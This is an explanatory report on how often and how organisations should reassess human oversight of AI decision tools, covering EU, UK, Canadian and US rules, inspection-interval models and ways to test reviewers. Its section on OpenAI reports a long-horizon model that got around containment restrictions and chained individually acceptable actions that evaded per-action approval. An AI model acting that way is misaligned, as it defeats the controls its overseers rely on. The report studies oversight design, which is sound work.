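None of these expressly requires the deployer to check its reviewers, though the provider's instructions could. If they made yearly refresher training part of the oversight measures, for example, the deployer would have good reason to treat that interval as binding. A deployer therefore needs to read both the instructions and the Act to know what it must do.

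The minimum period for keeping logs can be too short for a reassessment. If the benefits office kept its logs for only six months and reassessed its oversight once a year, half the year's evidence would be gone by the time of each reassessment.

Article 27 comes closer to explicitly requiring organisations to revisit oversight. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. Before first use, they must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights and describe how they will carry out human oversight. If they later consider that any part of the assessment has changed or is out of date, they must update it.

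An office that described its oversight when caseworkers handled 40 claims a day would struggle to defend that description once they handled 120. But the duty to update applies only when the deployer considers that something has changed, so it works better for sudden changes, such as a new use of the tool, than for a gradual loss of attention that nobody notices. The deployer can also meet the duty by correcting the document, without measuring how well reviewers perform.

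The Omnibus makes this assessment easier to complete. Deployers may refer to or reuse relevant parts of the impact assessment they carried out under data protection law, and the EU's AI Office must develop a questionnaire template. However, a deployer that reuses an old passage about oversight may repeat its mistakes.

### Does the Act imply a duty to recheck reviewers?

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. This may oblige deployers to check reviewers again after launch, depending on how it is interpreted.

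There is a good argument that a duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary training also requires deployers to reassess whether those people still have it. A deployer uses a system for months or years, and what is "necessary" depends on the system. A caseworker trained before an update may no longer have the necessary training. An office that keeps sending claims to that caseworker is still assigning oversight, and it can hardly know that it complies unless it checks.

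The structure of Article 26, however, suggests that deployers have no duty to retest reviewers. The article sets time limits elsewhere, including annual reports on certain police uses of biometric identification and six months for keeping logs, so the drafters seem less likely to have left out retesting by accident. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures. A duty to have competent reviewers is also not a duty to test them, since an office with competent caseworkers would comply even if it had never tested anyone.

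The more convincing reading is that reviewers must remain competent for as long as they oversee the system, but the deployer may decide how to ensure this. An authority then could not find a breach merely because the office had skipped a yearly test. But if the authority suspected that caseworkers had stopped noticing wrongful refusals, training certificates from launch would be a weak defence. No court can have settled the point yet, because the duty does not apply before December 2027.

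The Commission may clarify it sooner. The Omnibus includes Article 26 among the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines.

These duties will not apply directly to every reviewer of a high-risk system. The Omnibus moves AI in machinery to a separate regime and requires the Commission to write AI requirements into the machinery rules. The Commission must reflect certain provisions there, including those on oversight by design and monitoring by the manufacturer, but it need not reflect Article 26.

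### The weaker duty on AI literacy

Article 4 applies more broadly, to providers and deployers of all AI systems, and has been in application since 2 February 2025. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skills to use AI in an informed way.

The Omnibus weakened the AI literacy requirement. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", taking account of people's knowledge, experience and training, and the context in which they use the system. They need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. The preamble explains that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular.

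Before Article 4 was relaxed, an organisation could have argued that it had to measure AI literacy to know whether the level was sufficient. That argument is now much weaker. The change matters less for high-risk systems, because Article 26 still requires competent reviewers. The preamble to the original Act, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, describes an "adequate level of AI literacy" as part of the competence these reviewers need, though a preamble guides interpretation and does not create duties by itself. An office with a high-risk system could not rely on the relaxed Article 4 to stop checking its caseworkers, because Article 26 governs their competence.

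### Draft standards on human oversight

Technical standards may eventually give these broad duties more detail. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU has published a European standard's reference in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Following a draft does not give a provider this presumption.

The relevant draft is prEN 18229-3, on human oversight. The German standards body DIN issued an English version on 7 August 2026, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists its contents. The headings "Review of oversight assignments" (clause 5.2.6) and "Testing for automation bias" (clause 5.5.2) correspond closely to reassessment. Other clauses cover overload, the time available to react, training material, and measures that deployers must implement.

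The headings don't show who must carry out a review, how often, or what counts as passing. The page numbers suggest that the clauses on reviewing assignments and testing for automation bias are short, since each shares a page with several others. Neither is likely to contain a detailed test procedure, so organisations will probably have to design much of the testing themselves even if the clauses remain in the final standard.

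ISO/IEC 42105 is an international project to develop guidance on human oversight of AI systems. Such guidance creates no legal duty, although a contract can make it binding between the parties. An organisation should confirm with ISO that a final edition exists before citing it, because a draft can still change.

### Guidance from data protection authorities

Data protection authorities have been more specific than lawmakers. The EDPS checklist of May 2026 includes several controls that involve reassessing human oversight while the system is in operation.

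| What to examine | Timing in the checklist |
|---|---|
| The oversight protocol | When the system is updated |
| Reviewers' decisions without the system's help | Periodically |
| Reviewers' response to seeded errors, including accuracy and speed | Regularly, if this harms neither their performance nor the people affected |
| Overrides and other decisions in the logs | Periodic internal audits |
| A sample of the logs, covering different types of outcome | At a defined sampling rate, such as 10% |
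| Measures of oversight, such as the error detection rate | Periodically, with reports to management |
| The underlying causes of a failure | After the failure |

A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real or simulated cases to see whether reviewers notice it. The EDPS calls this a "red team" anomaly injection. Including both seeded errors and unaided decisions is sensible because they measure different abilities.

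The checklist also recommends an independent audit that covers reviewers' roles, an up-to-date list of the skills each role requires, and a maximum workload per shift. These are partly management matters, but an assessor can compare them with actual practice. For example, if the maximum is 40 claims and caseworkers are handling 120, the assessor can identify the problem without an experiment.

Even the 10% sample given as an example can take a lot of staff time. In the benefits office, 10% of a caseworker's 120 daily claims is 12. If an auditor spent ten minutes on each, as caseworkers could at launch, auditing one caseworker would take two hours a day, or 30% of the auditor's 400-minute day. Auditing twenty caseworkers would take six full-time auditors. The office could choose a smaller sample, but it would need longer to detect uncommon errors.

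The checklist is a self-assessment tool for the EU's own institutions. The EDPS states that the checklist is not designed for formal compliance assessment and does not determine where the law requires human oversight. A national benefits office may use it but is not required to. For most items it sets no interval, so an organisation could test its reviewers once every five years and still call the testing periodic.

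#### The United Kingdom

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, also covers human oversight in its AI audit toolkit. The toolkit's *Human review* section recommends that organisations regularly assess where human review is most useful. It also recommends that they log overrides with reasons, give reviewers a manageable caseload, and make sure reviewers are independent enough to influence senior decisions.

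Much of the testing in the toolkit concerns the AI system. The test plan should set out a sampling method, a sample size, target accuracy rates and an acceptable tolerance, so that people can check whether the system's errors stay within limits. The ICO also suggests testing reviewers through "mystery shopping", in which an organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to check that the reviewers' input is meaningful. It lists this as an option to consider, not as a way to meet its expectations.

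The toolkit is guidance and sets no interval for reassessment, but it warns that ineffective human review may breach the UK's data protection law, which is binding. That law treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that extra rules apply when such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The organisation must then give people information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

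This gives a UK organisation a practical reason to recheck its reviewers, even though no rule requires it to do so every year. Suppose a benefits office classifies its refusals as human decisions because caseworkers examine each one. If the caseworkers later start approving the refusals without looking at them, the decisions may legally count as solely automated. The office might then be breaking the extra rules even though its software and procedures haven't changed.

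The ICO issued this version as a draft for consultation on 31 March 2026, to reflect the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The previous version remains available until the ICO finalises the new one, so an organisation should check which version is current before relying on the details. The toolkit still refers to Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation, whereas the draft explains the newer Articles 22A to 22D. The ICO also plans to use the guidance in developing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

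Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in a report of 14 September 2026 that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee argued that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, chief scientific adviser at a UK government department but writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers must also be able to act in time.

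The committee recommended a risk-based AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent statutory oversight body. These are proposals to the government, and organisations have no duty to follow them unless they become law.

Crick also cites Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that such policies often assume people can do things that the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably. A rule that only requires a human to be present is open to this criticism. Requiring the organisation to assess that person partly addresses it, provided the assessment measures performance and not just attendance at a course.

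### Public-sector rules in Canada and the United States

Canada links human involvement to the impact of a decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal institutions and covers tools that assist officials as well as tools that decide alone. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that a tool remains covered even when an officer makes the final decision.

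Before launch, the institution must complete a questionnaire that determines the system's impact level. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Level I covers decisions with little or no impact, and level IV covers those with very high impacts that are often irreversible.

Before the directive changed in June 2025, it allowed systems at levels I and II to make decisions without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people had to be able to intervene at specific points, and a person had to make the final decision. The training requirements increased with each level. Level I had none, level II required documentation, level III added training courses, and level IV required recurring courses and a way to verify that staff had completed them.

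At level III, an official had to make the final decision in cases with high and possibly lasting effects, but the directive did not require that official to have recurring training. Even at level IV, the institution had to verify that people had completed the training, but completing it does not show that they can still catch an error.

The official responsible for the programme, usually an assistant deputy minister, had to review and update the impact assessment "on a scheduled basis", including when the system's functions or scope changed. The institution also had to monitor outcomes on a schedule. The directive did not set the length of either interval. Its two-year review covered the directive itself, not each system.

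According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the June 2025 amendments followed the fourth such review. They strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. Federal institutions should check the amended directive for their current duties, since the requirements for each level may have changed. The directive binds them through government policy, and non-compliance can lead to measures under the Financial Administration Act. It does not bind private companies that use AI for their own purposes.

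The US rule addresses reviewers more directly. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), an Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum known as M-25-21, sets requirements for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. As in the EU's draft guidelines, adding a human does not remove a system from the category.

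For these systems, agencies must ensure "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" of the people who interpret and act on the AI's output. The training must fit the system and how the agency uses it, and the agency decides how often to give it. Agencies also have an explicit duty to assess reviewers after launch. The memorandum does not specify what form the assessment must take, so an agency could try to satisfy this duty with a short quiz.

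Agencies must also complete an impact assessment that includes a schedule for periodic reassessments and a procedure for reassessing after a "significant modification". The definition is useful well beyond the US government. It covers an update to the system, or to the conditions or context of its use, that changes the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. The update that made the benefits tool count back payments as income could easily qualify. A large rise in caseload is a less certain case, but it might qualify as a change in conditions.

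Someone within the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they followed the required practices. If a use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI function.

The practices do not apply to national security systems or the intelligence agencies. A small, time-limited pilot is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, although the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. The officer may also waive individual requirements if following them would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, but must then certify each year that the waiver remains valid. An agency that waives the assessment of its reviewers must therefore revisit that decision every year, even though an agency that carries out the assessments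 may choose a longer interval.

Memorandum M-25-21 binds agencies but gives the public no rights. OMB can replace it without new legislation, as it did when Vought rescinded the previous memorandum, M-24-10. An agency should confirm that M-25-21 is still in force before basing a schedule on it.

### The instruments compared

In the table, "no interval" means that the instrument does not give a number of months or years.

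| Instrument | What to reassess | Who does it | When | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Risks from the system | Provider | Regularly, with no interval | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 72 | Whether the system still meets the requirements, including oversight by design | Provider | Throughout the system's life, with no interval | Binding from the same dates |
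| AI Act, Article 26 | The system's operation, and by implication reviewers' competence | Deployer | During use, with no interval | Binding from the same dates |
| AI Act, Article 27 | The rights assessment, including its description of oversight | Public bodies and some private deployers | When the deployer considers it out of date | Binding from the same dates |
| AI Act, Article 4 | No explicit reassessment, only support for AI literacy | Provider and deployer | No interval | Binding now |
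| prEN 18229-3, from DIN | Oversight assignments and automation bias, judging by the headings | Not stated in the headings | Not stated in the headings | Draft of a voluntary standard |
| EDPS checklist | Protocol, reviewers, logs and measures of oversight | EU institutions | After updates or periodically, with no interval | Voluntary self-assessment |
| ICO audit toolkit | Where human review is needed, and system accuracy | Organisations under UK data protection law | Regularly, with no interval | Guidance on binding law |
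| ICO draft on automated decisions | By implication, whether human involvement is still meaningful | Organisations under UK data protection law | No interval | Draft guidance on binding law |
| Joint Committee report, as Crick describes it | By implication, whether reviewers are informed and independent | Not specified | No interval | Recommendations to government |
| Canadian directive (text before June 2025), from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | Impact assessment and outcomes, with recurring training at level IV | Responsible official | On a schedule and after changes, with no interval | Binding on federal institutions |
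| M-25-21, from Vought | Reviewers, system performance and impact assessment | Federal agencies | Periodically and after significant modifications, with yearly checks of waivers only | Binding on agencies for high-impact AI |

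## At which points in a project should oversight be reassessed?

Because the law seldom fixes an interval, most organisations have to decide for themselves when to reassess oversight. There are three ways to time it:

- A checkpoint is a point in the project where work stops until an assessor has finished the reassessment.
- A calendar interval brings a reassessment round on a fixed date, whatever has happened since the last one.
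- A trigger is an event or a measured value that calls for a reassessment outside the calendar.

Gaube and colleagues' template for documenting oversight allows monitoring to be continuous, scheduled or triggered by other events. An organisation whose AI system affects important decisions will usually need all three, because each is poor at catching some kinds of decline.

### What each kind of timing misses

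Checkpoints suit planned changes. If the benefits office wants to extend its tool to disability payments, a manager has to approve the extension, and the office can require a reassessment first. But routine use has no natural end, so the office might run the tool for three years after its launch checkpoint without reaching another, while caseloads grow and caseworkers lose the habit of checking. Checkpoints also tend to come when people are keen to go ahead, and few managers will welcome an assessor who finds a problem after the office has announced a launch date.

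Reassessing at fixed calendar intervals catches gradual decline, including decline that nobody is measuring, but it is slow to catch sudden changes. If the office reassesses every January and July, and the provider changes the tool in February, caseworkers could miss a new kind of error for five months before the next reassessment.

Triggers can catch a sudden change within days, but only if someone notices it. Gradual decline may not set off a trigger, and a sudden change can go unnoticed if the provider updates a hosted tool without telling customers.

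A reassessment at a checkpoint or after a trigger can restart the schedule for regular reassessments only if it is a full one. If the office responds to an update by testing only whether caseworkers can spot misread income, it learns nothing new about their workload or authority.

### The question to settle at each stage

The table gives a schedule for the benefits office. An office that builds its own tool would replace the purchase checkpoint with one during development.

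| Stage | Question to settle | Evidence to have in hand |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Which errors must a person catch, and could a person catch them? | A list of harmful errors, the document that would reveal each one, and an estimate of checking time |
| Purchase | Will the contract let the office keep testing its oversight? | Terms on notice of updates, access to logs and a test copy of the tool, plus a list of known failures |
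| Pilot | Do caseworkers catch the errors that matter under realistic conditions? | Catch rates by type of error, at the caseload planned for launch |
| Launch | Can the whole team do what the pilot team did? | Test results for all caseworkers, a staffing plan, and a trial of the procedure for stopping decisions |
| Routine use | Has anything weakened since launch? | Trends in catch rate, override rate, caseload, turnover and successful appeals |
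| Update | Do caseworkers know what the new version gets wrong? | Results from both versions on the same past claims, and revised training |
| Expansion | Are caseworkers competent to judge the new cases? | Catch rates on the new type of claim, and a caseload forecast |
| Retirement | Can people take over the work, and will oversight last until they do? | Results of decisions made without the tool, and a list of open claims and appeals |

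At the design stage there are no reviewers to test yet, so the assessor has to work from examples. The office could take ten past wrongful refusals and ask which document would have exposed each mistake. If it is usually a payslip held in another system, the office can still add payslips to the caseworker's screen fairly cheaply. Gaube and colleagues suggest using their template in design reviews to reveal flaws and dependencies early.

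Oversight should be reassessed at the time of purchase because the contract determines what the office can find out later. Without a right to advance notice of updates, for example, the office can't rely on updates to trigger a reassessment. The purchase is easy to overlook because it seems to be about price and features.

Oversight tends to look better in a pilot than it will in normal use, because participants know they are being watched and often have fewer cases. The office should therefore run at least part of the pilot at the planned caseload. It should also use seeded errors, because a small pilot may contain no serious ones. If the tool makes a particular mistake in one claim out of 500, a pilot of 300 claims has about a 55% chance of containing no examples of it.

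Retiring the tool needs a checkpoint because caseworkers may move to other jobs while it is still making recommendations, and those who stay may not have decided a claim by hand for years. The evidence on skill loss is too mixed to predict whether they still can, so the office should test them before it switches the tool off.

At any of these checkpoints, the assessor may conclude that the oversight level itself should change.

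### Triggers and example thresholds

The thresholds below are examples. An organisation should set its own according to the errors it can tolerate and how much its figures normally vary.

| Trigger | Illustrative threshold | What to examine first |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The new version changes more than 2% of recommendations on a fixed set of past claims, or changes the caseworker's screen | Whether training covers the new errors |
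| New user group | A team that nobody has tested starts using the tool | That team's catch rate |
| Rise in caseload | Claims per caseworker stay at least 25% above the launch figure for four weeks | Time spent on each claim |
| Staff turnover | A quarter of caseworkers have joined since the last reassessment | New caseworkers' decisions without the tool |
| Incident | A caseworker approves one seriously harmful wrong decision | How the error got through, and whether similar ones did |
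| Fall in the catch rate | Caseworkers catch 70% or fewer of the seeded errors, compared with 80% at launch | Which errors they miss |
| Change in the override rate | The rate rises or falls by a third within three months, with no update to explain it | Whether the tool or the checking has changed |

The caseload threshold uses the launch figure as its baseline so that it catches gradual growth. If the daily caseload grew by 5% a month, it would take almost two years to rise from 40 claims to 120, and no single month's increase would look alarming. But the caseload would reach the threshold at 50 claims a day, when caseworkers still had eight minutes for each.

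An update that altered only 1% of recommendations would stay below the threshold in the table, even if every altered recommendation were a wrongful refusal. The office should therefore look at the types of claim affected as well as the overall percentage.

Small samples can set off false alarms. Suppose caseworkers still catch 80% of errors on average. If the office tests them with 20 seeded errors, they have about a one in five chance of catching 14 or fewer and falling to the 70% threshold through bad luck. With 100 seeded errors, the chance of catching 70 or fewer is only about 1%.

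An incident is the most reliable trigger in the table, but it comes after someone has been harmed. Appeals have the same drawback, though they can reveal errors that nobody in the office noticed. The EDPS checklist recommends providing an accessible appeal mechanism and recording how often reviewers agree with one another. The office could treat an increase in successful appeals as a trigger, but many wrongly refused claimants never appeal.

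### How long should the calendar interval be?

A standby generator can break down without anyone noticing until the next test or power cut. Oversight can also fail unnoticed, so the office can decide how often to reassess it by using a method that maintenance engineers use to decide how often to test such equipment.

Suppose a reassessment costs *C* and the office does one every *T* months, so it spends *C*/*T* a month. In any month, adequate oversight has a chance *p* of becoming inadequate. Inadequate oversight causes a loss of *L* a month until a reassessment reveals it.

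Over one interval, the chance that oversight fails is about *pT*. The failure could begin at any point in the interval, so on average it lasts for half the interval, *T*/2, before the office finds it. The expected loss per interval is therefore *pT* × *L* × *T*/2. Dividing this by the *T* months in the interval gives a monthly loss of *pLT*/2, and so:

Monthly cost ≈ *C*/*T* + *pLT*/2

Lengthening the interval saves money on reassessments but lets failures last longer. The cost is lowest where its derivative, −*C*/*T*² + *pL*/2, equals zero, which happens when:

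*T* = √(2*C*/(*pL*))

Suppose, with invented figures, that *C* is 10,000, *p* is 0.02 and *L* is 40,000. The loss might be 20 extra wrongful refusals a month, if the office values the harm from each one and the cost of correcting it at 2,000 in total. The best interval is √(20,000/800), or 5 months. If *L* were 4,000, it would be about 16 months.

Small changes to the interval have little effect on the total cost. In the first example, reassessing every 5 months costs 4,000 a month. Reassessing every 6 months costs less than 2% more, but reassessing once a year costs 41% more.

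*Inspection Policies*, a chapter of Nakagawa's *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* (2005), gives the same formula and notes that it has the same form as a classic rule for how often to reorder stock. The formula is an approximation that works best when *pT* is small. For the example with the larger loss, Nakagawa's exact equations give 4.9 months if the office minimises the total cost up to the discovery of a failure, and 5.2 months if it minimises the monthly cost over many cycles of failure and repair, assuming repairs are free. For the smaller loss, the figures are 15 and 18 months.

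#### When the assumptions fail

The model assumes that:

- the chance of failure is the same every month;
- oversight is either adequate or inadequate, and does not recover by itself;
- a reassessment takes no time, always gives the right answer and does not affect the reviewers;
- the office fixes any failure as soon as it finds one.

Real tests sometimes miss failures. In the journal article *Inspection policies*, Kaio and Osaki (1988) calculate that if each test has a chance *b* of overlooking a failure, the best interval between tests is the interval for perfect tests multiplied by √((1 − *b*)/(1 + *b*)). If the office's reassessment overlooks inadequate oversight 30% of the time, the interval in the first example falls from 5 months to about 3.7.

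This correction assumes that each test has a fresh chance of finding a failure that the previous one missed. That may be wrong for human oversight. If the seeded errors never include misread back payments, the office could repeat the test every week without learning that caseworkers miss them. It would need a better test, and running the same one more often would waste money.

False alarms are a reason to reassess less often. Suppose 10% of reassessments wrongly find adequate oversight to be inadequate, and each false alarm costs 20,000 in retraining and delayed claims. This adds about 2,000 to the average cost of a reassessment and lengthens the best interval to about 5.5 months. In a more detailed model, Kaio and Osaki found that an organisation facing both kinds of mistake should wait longer before its first test than between later ones.

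The chance of failure may also rise over time, for example as more of the original caseworkers leave. Nakagawa shows that equipment that wears out is best checked at shorter and shorter intervals. In one example, the first check comes after about 206 units of time, and the next three come at gaps of about 102, 85 and 75. The office should be wary of copying the long first gap, since training or staffing problems could appear soon after launch.

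The office may be able to detect a gradual decline before oversight becomes inadequate. In delay-time models, a defect appears some time before it causes a failure, and an inspection in between can prevent the failure. Wang's *Delay Time Modelling* traces this idea to Christer's 1976 work on building maintenance. If the catch rate took eight months to fall from 80% to an unacceptable 60%, a sufficiently sensitive test every five months would detect the decline in time.

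The hardest number to estimate is *p*. With *C* at 10,000 and *L* at 40,000, the best interval is 10 months if *p* is 0.005 and about 3 months if it is 0.05, so the formula gives useful guidance even when the risk is uncertain by a factor of ten. The office should count only the failures that its triggers would miss. If triggers promptly catch half of all failures, *p* falls from 0.02 to 0.01 and the interval grows from 5 months to 7.

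Some organisations will be reluctant to put a price on a wrongful refusal. They can instead limit the share of time that oversight is inadequate, which is about *pT*/2. Nakagawa uses a similar approach for a standby generator, looking for the longest interval that keeps below a chosen limit the chance that the generator has failed when the power goes out. With *p* at 0.02, a five-month interval leaves oversight inadequate about 5% of the time. To limit this to 2%, an office would have to reassess every two months.

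### How often do pilots and nuclear operators have to prove their skill?

Airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators also supervise automated systems that seldom fail, and regulators set fixed intervals for checking them. The table lists the main intervals.

| Group | Test of skill | Check during normal work | Recent practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airline captains | Proficiency check every 12 months, and a further check or simulator course every 6 months | Line check every 12 months | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days |
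| Other US airline pilots | Proficiency check or simulator training every 12 months, with stricter limits on the type of training every 24 months | No yearly line check | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days |
| UK airline flight crew | Proficiency check every 6 months | Line check every 12 months | Not covered by the rule on recurrent checks |
| US power reactor operators | Operating test every year, and a written exam in each training programme of up to 24 months | Observation by supervisors or trainers, with no fixed interval | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter |

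The US airline rules are in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. A proficiency check covers set manoeuvres and procedures and may take place in a simulator. In a line check, a check pilot observes an ordinary flight on a typical route. A pilot who fails a proficiency check may not fly for the airline again until they pass one. The six-month check in Britain comes from the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking* (2024).

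Pilots and reactor operators must also work under supervision again if they lack recent practice. Under the eCFR's *Pilot qualification* section, a pilot without three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days must make three under a check pilot's supervision, including one take-off with a simulated engine failure. Under the eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, a reactor operator who has worked too few shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. The subpart also requires the training programme to keep operators aware of changes to the plant's design and procedures.

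An organisation could copy this structure. The benefits office might test its caseworkers' skills every year, observe their ordinary work, and retest anyone who hasn't decided a claim without the tool in the past three months.

The intervals between checks on pilots and reactor operators are harder to apply to people who review AI output. An aircraft type or a reactor changes slowly, whereas a provider may update an AI tool several times a year, so a reviewer's training can go out of date between two annual checks. A plane crash is far worse than a wrongful refusal, which is a reason to check pilots more often, but an inadequate reviewer may let errors through every day.

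The tests also measure different things. A proficiency check mainly shows whether a pilot can handle an emergency when they know an examiner is present. A caseworker may have the skill to find an error and still miss it on a busy afternoon. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed far more cancers during normal work than in a dedicated session. Aviation and nuclear power also have realistic simulators and long lists of procedures to test, while an office with a new AI tool has to create its own test cases.

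Regulators do not derive these intervals from measurements of how fast skill fades, and they sometimes revise the checks. In 1993, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, proposed to stop requiring every reactor operator to pass an NRC-administered exam during a six-year licence. The organisations running the plants would continue to test their own staff and send the NRC their exams. A separate set of US reactor rules in the eCFR also uses the 24-month limit, but that is not evidence that 24 months is right for anyone else.

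### A reassessment after incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a triggered reassessment. OpenAI had developed a general-purpose model to work by itself for very long periods. After testing it, the company allowed limited internal use under monitoring. The model then took unwanted actions that the tests had not revealed, in some cases getting around restrictions meant to contain it, and OpenAI paused access.

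The incidents revealed a weakness in the oversight as well as in the model. Many controls on AI assistants either block an action or ask a person to approve it. OpenAI found that each action could look acceptable even though the sequence led to a result nobody would have approved. A person could therefore review every request carefully and still miss the problem.

Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions. It added an automated monitor that examines the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model had done. The company then reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. It then restored limited access,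 and several weeks later had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

The checkpoint before internal use had not been enough, because the tests did not cover this behaviour. Reassessing every six months would probably have been too slow. The trigger worked because OpenAI had kept the initial use small, was watching it, and could stop it.

The evidence that the new arrangement is adequate is weaker. It comes from OpenAI and includes no catch rates. The reruns covered failures OpenAI already knew about and could not reproduce the original situations exactly, so they are weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure. OpenAI also doesn't report testing the people who receive the alerts. A user who thinks an alert is false can let the session continue, and users who get frequent false alerts could learn to do so without looking. OpenAI says it made the first version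 deliberately conservative and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. That should help, but only testing users would show whether they make the right decision when an alert is real.

Signs of greater risk can also trigger a reassessment before any harm occurs. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for strengthening safeguards more urgently. One was an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other was preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's safety framework. An organisation that buys its AI tools could likewise reassess its oversight when a provider announces that the next version will have a risky new capability, before installing that version.

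## How can reviewers' skill and training be tested?

An organisation can test its reviewers by giving them cases whose correct answers it already knows and counting the errors they catch. Training records and override rates are easier to collect, but both can look good even when reviewers miss most errors.

Training records mainly show attendance. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a hypothetical checklist with an item on whether the overseer "has been made aware" of their tendency to overtrust AI. The benefits office could truthfully tick that box after a one-hour talk, without knowing whether any caseworker now catches more errors. As an alternative, the paper proposes having overseers monitor a system for a set time and recording whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. This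 requires people who know how to run such studies, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. The paper suggests adding these tests where a checklist gives unclear results. Under that rule the benefits office would not run them, because its checklist would clearly show that everyone had taken the course.

Override rates at least record what reviewers do, but they combine good and bad objections:

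Override rate = *eH* + (1 − *e*)*F*

Here *e* is the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong, *H* is the catch rate, and *F* is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that reviewers object to.

Suppose the tool gets 1% of 10,000 claims wrong and a caseworker overrides 1% of its recommendations. A careful caseworker might have overridden exactly the 100 wrong recommendations. One who picked 100 at random would correct only about one error and miss about 99.

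An override rate sets an upper limit on the share of errors that caseworkers catch, if the office knows how often the tool is wrong. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time and caseworkers override 2% of its recommendations, they catch at most 40% of the errors, even if every override is right. Ghanem (2026) similarly argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a framework for overseeing AI in software security, that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. That is fair over thousands of cases, but if the tool is wrong 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that a caseworker who reviews 100 claims had no errors to catch.

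### Four ways to test reviewers

To test caseworkers with seeded errors, the assessor first chooses errors that matter, such as back payments misread as income. The assessor then takes closed claims whose correct outcome is settled, changes the identifying details, and attaches a recommendation containing one of these errors. These claims go into the normal queue, along with similar claims that carry a correct recommendation. The test needs both kinds, because a caseworker who objects to everything will catch every seeded error. The software must prevent any test case from producing a real letter or payment. Afterwards, the assessor counts the objections and goes through the missed errors with the caseworkers.

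In an unaided test, the caseworker receives the claim and its documents but no recommendation, and the assessor compares their decision with the settled outcome. This shows whether they can still do the work without the tool, but not whether they would notice when the tool is wrong. Comparing the results of the two tests is more useful than either alone. If a caseworker decides back-payment claims correctly without help but approves the tool's wrong refusals of similar claims, they have the knowledge but are not applying it.

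The office can also hide the tool's recommendation until the caseworker has recorded a provisional decision, then show it and ask for a final decision. If the caseworker was right at first and switched to the tool's wrong answer, the record shows the tool's influence directly. If they were wrong both times, they probably lacked knowledge or information. However, this procedure may change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Ghanem cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on AI when they had to form a judgement before seeing its answer. Caseworkers who do well under this procedure may therefore do worse on the ordinary screen.

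In a second review, another qualified person decides a sample of the claims without seeing the tool's recommendation or the first caseworker's decision, and a third person settles any disagreement. The sample must include recommendations the caseworker approved, since those contain the missed errors. Second review can reveal errors that nobody thought to seed, and it lets the office estimate how often the tool is wrong. It measures the catch rate slowly, because a sample of 300 claims would contain only about three errors if the tool were wrong 1% of the time.

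| Test | Main cost | Risk to claimants | How reviewers could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Building realistic cases, and the time to review them | A false letter or payment goes out if the safeguard fails, and real claims wait longer | Learn to recognise test cases, warn colleagues, or object to almost everything |
| Unaided decisions | The full time it takes to decide by hand | None if the claims are closed, but delays and human mistakes if they are live | Consult the tool secretly, or take unusual care |
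| Judgement recorded first | Extra time on each claim, and a change to the software | Slower decisions | Enter a quick guess, then copy the tool |
| Second review | A second person's time, and sometimes a third's | An error may take effect before the review finds it, and more staff see private files | Agree to confirm each other's decisions, or take care only with claims likely to be sampled |

If deciding a claim by hand takes ten minutes, 40 unaided decisions fill a caseworker's 400-minute day. Reviewing 40 seeded errors takes a little over two hours at the current pace of three minutes and twenty seconds each, and the office can spread them over several weeks.

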